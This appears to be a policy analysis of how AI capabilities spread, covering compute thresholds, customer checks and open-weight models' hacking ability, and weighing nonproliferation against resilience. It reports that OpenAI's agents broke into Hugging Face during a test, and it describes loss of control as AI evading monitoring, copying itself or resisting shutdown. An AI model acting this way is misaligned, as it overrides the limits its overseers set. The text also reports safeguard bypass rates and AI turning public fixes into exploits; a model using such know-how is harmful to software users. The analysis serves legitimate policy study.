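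The best outside evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

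Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally:

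speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

Doing research two to three times faster with the same amount of compute for experiments takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest improvements run out first. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

The same formula suggests why this work is tied to the frontier. A company with equally good researchers and AI assistants, but a hundredth of the compute for experiments, would find better methods at a tenth of the speed. It would probably be even slower, since the assistants need chips too. The equal weighting is an assumption and could be wrong. If researchers learned to get the same information from much smaller experiments, a large cluster would matter less.

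A register of clusters would not have revealed the acceleration because, according to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Even an official who tracked Anthropic's training runs as well as its chips could have missed it. METR needed interviews, scores for unreleased models and access to internal records. Anthropic provided these voluntarily and kept the right to redact.

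Customer checks would have added nothing either, because the developers are already known and governments mostly rely on them to report how they use their chips. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a weakness of this self-reporting. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

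**Very large fleets.** Developers can also put far more computing into using a model than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users. This is a loose comparison, not a measurement, but the hardware makes a large gap plausible. An eight-chip server can hold a trillion-parameter model. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 184,000 such servers, while a cluster at the November 2026 export threshold has that of about 95. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the same model, but few people could assemble even a fleet of 95 servers.

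**Loss of control.** A developer could lose control of an AI system that evaded its monitoring, copied itself elsewhere or resisted being switched off. This is most likely to happen first with an unreleased frontier model, inside the company that made it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test. A customer check could help only later, if an escaped system or someone acting for it tried to rent chips under a false name.

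Large clusters are therefore a sensible place to look for the first serious loss of control, but perhaps not for later ones. Heim and Pilz warn that future models of a given ability could turn out to be inherently uncontrollable. If so, loss of control would become a fixed-level harm as that ability spread, and someone with a modest server could eventually start a system that nobody could stop.

### A lead over another state

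Rivalry between states is different because a government may want to slow its rival even when it can't keep any particular ability secret. A slightly better model can be very valuable in war and espionage, as it can in a lawsuit or in financial trading. The advantage depends on who has the better model now and who can run more of it, so the spread of last year's model gives neither side an edge if both have it.

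By a rough estimate, if effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, denying a rival half its compute sets it back by log 2 ÷ log 12 of a year, or a little over three months. The delay would be shorter if the rival copied the leader's models and methods.

Denying a rival chips also limits how many copies of a model it can run, even when the model's weights are public. A country with a tenth as many chips can run a tenth as many copies of the same model, whether it uses them to analyse intelligence, design weapons or write software for its industry. This is the better argument for slowing a rival while older capabilities spread, because it holds even if the two sides' models are equally good.

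A lead of a few months is probably worth little for weapons, because armies take years to adopt new equipment. It may matter more for work done on a computer, where a new model can replace the old one in a day. Some military tasks also need only a good enough model. Once a system can reliably recognise a tank in a photograph, a better model adds little, and the rival will soon reach the same point.

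The value of a short lead also depends on whether it grows. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a country six months ahead might use its better models to extend its lead. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, though she describes her most dramatic projection as naive. If the acceleration levels off, the leader's rival stays about as far behind, and the leader has to keep maintaining the controls to hold its position.

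Denying computing to a rival country is the one case in which the customer's identity matters more than the customer's work. Denial can succeed as long as the rival can't make or smuggle enough chips. It doesn't protect against harms that require only a fixed level of capability, because both countries, and everyone else, will reach that level within months.

### Hard cases

The line between ability and scale blurs when someone gives an old model more attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

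chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If each attempt occupies an eight-chip server for an hour, 100 attempts take about four days on one rented server, which would not trigger any cluster rule. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, reaching the same 63% chance takes a million server-hours, which is 114 years on one server but between five and six hours on a site the size of Colossus 2. Monitoring large clusters therefore covers only the cases where the old model succeeds very rarely, but often enough that a large cluster can make up for it.

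Reflection AI's tests show the effect on a small scale. On a DNA-design task, Beam succeeded in 82% of its attempts and solved each of the ten problems at least once in three tries. On another task in the same benchmark, it averaged 28% across all attempts, but 52% when only the best of three tries on each problem counted. That is higher than the 46% average of Kimi K3, the best of the 13 models, although Kimi K3 would also gain from extra tries.

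Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. A program can test software in seconds, so thousands of failures matter little. In biology, the real test is often an experiment that takes days and requires a skilled person. An old model with a lot of computing power is therefore a more immediate concern in hacking than in biology.

Better tools are harder for a cluster rule to handle because they may need hardly any additional computing. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight frontier models that could use biology software and laboratory automation, and found that they matched or exceeded experts on practical tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once developers build such tools around language models. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices using them, so a better interface might raise the novices' scores without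 any change to the model. A model that was below a dangerous level at release could pass it a year later, once someone writes the right software, and reports on training runs would not record the change.

Running AI at large scale does not always require a cluster, because separate copies of a finished model can work independently. A fraud campaign that writes to a million people could run on a thousand gaming computers in separate homes, or on small rentals from dozens of cloud companies. The November 2026 export rule adds up a customer's chips across linked data centers, but the computers in such a campaign don't need to be linked. Automated research is harder to spread out this way, because the copies have to share results and many of their experiments are training runs.

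## What does the spread of hacking ability show?

Cyberattack is the harm the 2024 cloud proposal named, and researchers have measured the spread of hacking ability unusually closely. An attack on software needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner does not allow. AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities before they became good at building exploits. Some of the disagreement about how far hacking ability has spread comes from confusing these two skills.

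### The model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The company described it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability, which would make serious attacks much easier, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing to let them repair important software first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, reports that participants have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

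Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of the model. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. The new model probably accounts for only part of the increase, because Mozilla had also become much better at directing the models and filtering out noise, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

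### Were Anthropic's claims exaggerated?

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into the Cyber-ECI, a hacking version of its general capabilities index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 real flaws in one browser component and counts how many of 16 levels of control it gains with each. Epoch AI also adjusted for tests that no model can pass in full. ExploitGym's makers estimate that only 60 to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

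By this measure Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on tests too easy to separate the two models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw a jump. It tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks and take them over step by step. On one network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

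The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

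Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clear advance was in building exploits. But building exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and so leaves people fewer false alarms to check.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 separate hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

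AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, so even a complete success would not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

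The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It rated the model equal to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in hacking, but only equal to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability. So in June, the best open-weight model was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time it gave access to selected security partners, as Anthropic had done for a much longer period. In October Barry found that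 GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's separate tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's separate tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
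| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure is higher than the four months that Epoch AI measured for general ability, probably mainly because of the jump in April. Mythos Preview reached the level that the old trend predicted for around November, so an open-weight developer that stayed its usual distance behind that trend would not match it until 2027.

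The choice of tests also matters, because the Cyber-ECI depends mostly on exploit building, where closed models had just made their largest gains. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. The near tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of equal ability, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have reached the practical maximum on that test.

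Some of the difference between the two lags may come from the counting method, since a stricter rule raises the general figure to six months.

Fasano and colleagues go further than the index and conclude that models comparable to Mythos Preview now exist. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted models are safer. The index is consistent with comparable models existing or not, depending on the date used. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from Barry's study gives March or April.

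Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step for an open-weight model, but not that it matches the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

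### From published fix to working attack

Anyone can read the code of an open-source program such as Firefox, including fixes that have not yet reached users. The time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users is called the patch gap. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can exploit the flaw during that time. Such attacks used to require scarce expertise.

In June, Anthropic tested how far AI had removed that obstacle. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes without help. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The Decoder quotes Anthropic's estimate that one person could now work through a month's fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. However, few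 people had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on the public models it tested.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, they gave the model only the information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours to produce an attack. Success meant a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

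GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The six successes in six cases are impressive but not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks should be harder. The $1,000 also leaves out preparation; the whole Firefox project, including a realistic test environment and early trials, cost more than $100,000. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack, although the researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

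GLM-5.3's success rate is higher than the eight in 18 that Mythos Preview achieved on Firefox, but this does not show that GLM-5.3 is the better hacker. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Ament and colleagues counted whole releases. A release contains many fixes, and an attacker needs only one that leads to a usable attack.

### How much time do defenders have?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so defenders had less than five months before a model with broadly similar skills became public. If GLM-5.3 is still well short of Mythos Preview, they have somewhat longer before a full equivalent appears, but perhaps not much longer. In late October, Ament and colleagues wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due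 in early November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

Defenders used the time to find a great many flaws, but attackers can learn from each repair where to look. Organisations that are slow to install updates could be worse off, because the flaws would otherwise have stayed hidden longer.

The patch gap gives attackers days instead of months. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. If fixes became public at a steady rate and all went out in the next weekly update, about five in seven would be public for more than two days before the update. Two days is the longest GLM-5.3 had for any attack. The real exposure is probably greater, since some fixes go through a test version of the browser first.

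Many organisations take longer still to install an update once it is available, because their staff may need to test it or shut down a system during installation. Most cyberattacks already use flaws that the software maker knows about but the victim has not yet repaired. In April, Chmura expected such attacks to increase over the following months. The Firefox study shows that an attack of this kind has become cheap, but it does not show how many criminals have carried one out.

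Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools as much as the companies that Anthropic chose. Z.ai has a fair point about who gets the head start, since a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be anyone's partner. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

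### Does expensive hardware keep attackers out?

In the week of the Mythos announcement, Nathan Lambert argued that a downloadable model of equal ability would endanger fewer people than many feared, because few attackers could afford to run it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, roughly twice as many as the other leading models. He thought running it would take something like 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day.

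Lambert presented these numbers as illustrations, and they are consistent with each other. At 8 bits per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 GB, which is the combined memory of 100 H100s. The open-weight models that came later need far less memory by the same arithmetic. Digital Applied (2026) puts GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is built on the same base model. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

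| Model | Parameters | Weights at 8 bits | H100s needed to hold them | Daily cost at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Lambert's guess) | 8 trillion | 8,000 GB | 100 | $10,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 10 | $1,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB | 4 | $400 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits halves the figures in the last three columns, so GLM-5.3 can fit on a single rented server with eight H100s and leave some memory free. The barrier Lambert described would exist for a model of 8 trillion parameters, but a model less than a tenth that size has much of the ability. Lambert was surprised by this. In August, he asked in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) how such a small model could match the leading public American ones, and suggested that the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at its job.

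Some people can run a model of this kind at home. The programmer jyn reports in *a year to fix security* that GLM-5.3-Flash produces about 20 tokens a second on a graphics card costing roughly $6,000, and that it also runs on a $9,500 Mac. This is the smaller version, so the Firefox results may not apply to it. Speed is also a problem for anyone trying to beat a weekly update. If a quarter of the $1,000 in the Firefox study paid for text that the model wrote, at GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 per million tokens, that would be about 57 million tokens. A home machine working on one request at a time would need about a month to write that much, and by then the fix would have reached most users. A slow machine is more useful for attacking old flaws that the victim hasn't fixed.

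Attackers who are in a hurry can pay a hosting company. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. The same run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Z.ai sold subscriptions to GLM-5.2 for programmers from $12.60 a month, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A subscription that cheap presumably limits how much a customer can use the model.

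A thousand dollars is too much for a bored teenager but very little for a criminal group, especially since one exploit can work against many victims until they update their software. Hardware is therefore no longer a barrier to serious criminals, at least for attacks like the one on Firefox.

Lambert's argument has held up better on another point, that a model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it use them effectively. Mozilla found the same when searching for flaws, and Ament and colleagues spent most of their money on preparation and experiments rather than the final attacks. Building a good harness still takes skill, but once somebody publishes or sells one, others can copy it as easily as the weights.

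### What customer checks could have seen

If the US government had required cloud companies to check their customers throughout this period, it would have learned almost nothing about the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is American and was already known to be a very large customer. Officials needed to know what the model could do. If developers had been required to report test results, as under the revoked 2023 order, officials could have learned this before the public announcement, perhaps as much as seven weeks before if Cloutier and colleagues are right about when training finished.

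Training GLM-5.3 would have been harder to notice. American cloud companies would have had something to report only if Z.ai had rented computing from them, directly or through a reseller. Even then, the run was probably far below the provisional trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP. GLM-5.2 uses only 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so most of its 753 billion parameters are idle at any moment. Even with 50 billion active parameters, pre-training would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the trigger, but the training sets that developers have disclosed contain tens of trillions.

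GLM-5.3 became better at hacking through post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training" and that the base model was the same. A provider watching for a large new training run might have seen only a customer continuing to work on an old model, and much of that work resembles inference. Export controls could still have slowed Z.ai by limiting the chips it could use, but they would not have warned anyone about the new ability.

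The use of AI for hacking was easiest to detect when only closed models were capable enough. Anthropic has detected and described hacking campaigns that used its models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that capable open-weight models are the more urgent problem because criminals can run them privately, where no developer sees the requests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

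If someone ran GLM-5.3 on a rented server, the provider would see an account using about eight chips for a couple of days. That looks like thousands of other small jobs and is about a hundredth of the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal had no minimum size, so they would have covered the account if the customer was foreign. They probably would not have prevented an attack, but they could have given investigators a name afterwards, which was the purpose of the 2021 order. If the attacker instead paid a hosting company for the model's answers, the proposal probably would not have applied, because it covered companies that rent out processors, storage and networks.

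Ament and colleagues used several such providers, and their activity looked the same as a real attacker's except for its stated purpose. A provider that verified their identities would have known they were researchers at Epoch AI. But a criminal might have passed the same check with a stolen identity, and could have avoided it entirely by running the model on a home computer.

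## What can be done before and after a capability spreads?

Checking cloud customers does little to stop someone who already has a capable model on a home computer. Governments have a better chance of preventing harm earlier, while only a few developers have the new ability and everyone else can still prepare. Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It exists because a dangerous ability usually appears first in the most expensive models, whose developers a government can identify.

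### Warning time

The length of the buffer depends on two dates:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by learning of the danger sooner. The buffer for Claude Mythos Preview was less than five months, and a confidential report at the end of training might have lengthened it by as much as seven weeks without delaying any model's release.

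Pilz and colleagues base their recommendations on this early warning. They want large developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and governments to require them to share the results. Officials or independent bodies may need access to the models. Developers should give the model weights only to responsible researchers. Governments can use the warning time to restrict the physical inputs an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment, and to pay leading developers to build defensive tools.

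Some of those tools would need new legal permission. A program that defends a power company's network may have to act before a human can approve each step, and one that looks for AI-written manipulation may have to read private messages. If no defence is good enough, Pilz and colleagues would consider a moratorium on particular research. Heim and Pilz add that governments should prepare tighter controls on compute before they need them.

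### Toner's case against relying on nonproliferation

Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she objects to the conclusion that governments must keep such models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She separates policies with a frontier target, which concern whatever the best model is at the time, from policies with a fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. A government can keep watching the frontier, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so the government would have to watch more and more people.

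She compares this to a world in which bombs need less uranium every year. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She does favour modest delays, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. She mainly proposes using the buffer for large projects that make society harder to hurt. For hacking, these include helping power and water companies rework their security and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

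Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### The case for limiting spread

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might not need a licence, but they would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers, tamper-evident cameras would confirm the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove they had destroyed obsolete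 ones. The chips could also use signal delays to determine their location and shut down if someone took them to the wrong country.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. They don't think a company can keep its weights from a determined superpower without crippling itself, since many of its researchers are foreign. They consider a superpower obtaining weights less dangerous than a developer publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are more likely than states to use such weapons.

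This argument is most persuasive for biology, where a better model may not be able to undo an attack. Even a short delay is valuable if one successful attack could kill millions. Rivals also have a reason to cooperate, as the United States and Russia did in securing nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Only a few companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so persuading them to wait could delay the spread considerably. But several of the most important companies are Chinese, so American law alone cannot make them wait.

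Chip controls are poorly suited to this purpose. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers is true mainly of giant ones, and a terrorist with downloaded weights needs perhaps eight chips. Toner thinks chip controls are more promising for limiting how many organisations can train frontier models.

### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urged governments to complement limits on a capability's spread by reducing the damage expected at any given level of spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

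Kapoor and Narayanan give the reasoning in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Security researchers have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. These tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own software. The comparison applies less well to building exploits, where AI made its clearest advance in 2026, than to finding flaws.

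They argue that real nonproliferation would require licences for open-weight models and for access to closed ones, giving governments lasting control over what people may build and publish. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted it for fear that it would help criminals, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A policy that depends on restriction could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

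Instead, they would fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws. They admit that governments have done little of this. Such programs take legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

### How long does the buffer have to be?

Hendrycks and colleagues' plan can work indefinitely only if dangerous models keep needing many chips and nobody publishes their weights. Otherwise, its controls only lengthen the buffer before a dangerous capability spreads, and somebody still has to build defences in that time.

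Toner's approach, like that of Pilz and colleagues, works only if the buffer lasts at least as long as the defences take to build. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but developing drugs and repairing hospital computer systems take years, so that work has to start while the capability is still only forecast. In 2025, Toner thought there was already clear warning of models that could help novices create known pathogens. A government that agreed with her has had more than a year to prepare.

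Kapoor and Narayanan assume that restrictions delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Their approach relies least on that delay, but it assumes that society can absorb the harm done before its defences are ready. That is plausible for most hacking, since victims usually recover, but much less plausible for a pandemic.

Most measured lags are between three and eight months. The eight-month figure is a British government estimate for Chinese open-weight models, cited in IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). These lags support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of the time available under present practice. They are weaker evidence of how much time strict controls could provide, because they arose while companies were mostly free to publish.

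### Where to set a reporting threshold

Early warning requires a rule about who must report. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, costs $1 billion and produces the first model with some dangerous ability. Officials could require reports on every run at least a fifth as large. They could define that threshold as a fixed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as a fifth of the largest run to date, or as $200 million of spending. Or they could require a report whenever a model shows the dangerous ability in a test, regardless of the size of its training run.

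Now move forward two years, assuming that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. The largest run uses 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and costs about $13 billion. Reproducing the dangerous ability takes a ninth of the original compute, at about half the price per operation:

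$1 billion ÷ (3² × 1.4²) ≈ $57 million

| Training run two years later | Fixed: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Moving: a fifth of the largest run | Spending: $200 million | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader: 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, $13 billion | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A large follower: 10²⁷ FLOP, $510 million | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A small developer reproducing the old ability: 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $57 million | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught, if someone tests it |
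| A user fine-tuning a published model: 10²² FLOP, $5,000 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the user tests and reports it |

Every threshold based on size misses small developers. If the compute needed to reproduce the capability fell sixfold a year instead of threefold, reproducing it would cost only about $14 million.

The fixed threshold also covers more companies every year. After two years it is 1/125 the size of the largest run, so officials would receive many reports about ordinary models. The moving threshold keeps the number of reporting companies small and suits a government that wants to follow the frontier. But it exempts a run as large as the one that caused the alarm, even though a run of that size would by then produce a stronger model because of better methods.

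A spending threshold mostly spares universities and small companies. It loosens as computing gets cheaper, since $200 million would buy nearly twice as many operations after two years. Accountants would also have to decide how much of the cost of a company's own data center to assign to one model. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive instead applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easier to check, but a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a frontier model without being covered.

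Only the capability test measures the danger itself. However, it can't be run before a model exists, and new tools can later bring out abilities that it missed. Testing is also a heavier burden for a small developer than reporting a number. A workable compromise would be to require developers to report training runs above a moving compute threshold in advance, and to test any sufficiently general model, whatever its size, before publishing its weights.

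### Testing and controlling releases

American policy on model releases has been inconsistent. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary security assessments of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, even one in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Mills, researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards.

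Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). American customers lost access too, although the directive did not target them. Even a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have kept that level of general ability from the public for less than six months, until Amazon published Ergo.

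Licensing has other drawbacks. An article in Lawfare warns that a process with unknown standards may reward companies for good relations with the government as much as for safety. It adds that some of the most serious risks may come from models a company uses only internally, which a rule about releases doesn't cover.

Testing an open-weight model is most useful if the developer is willing to withhold it after a bad result. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but this did not make them hard to bypass. A developer that waits longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Developers could agree to wait together, but Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law discourages them from cooperating on safety. A bipartisan bill would give such cooperation limited legal protection.

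### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a head start. Through it, the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to TechBriefly (2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 bugs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

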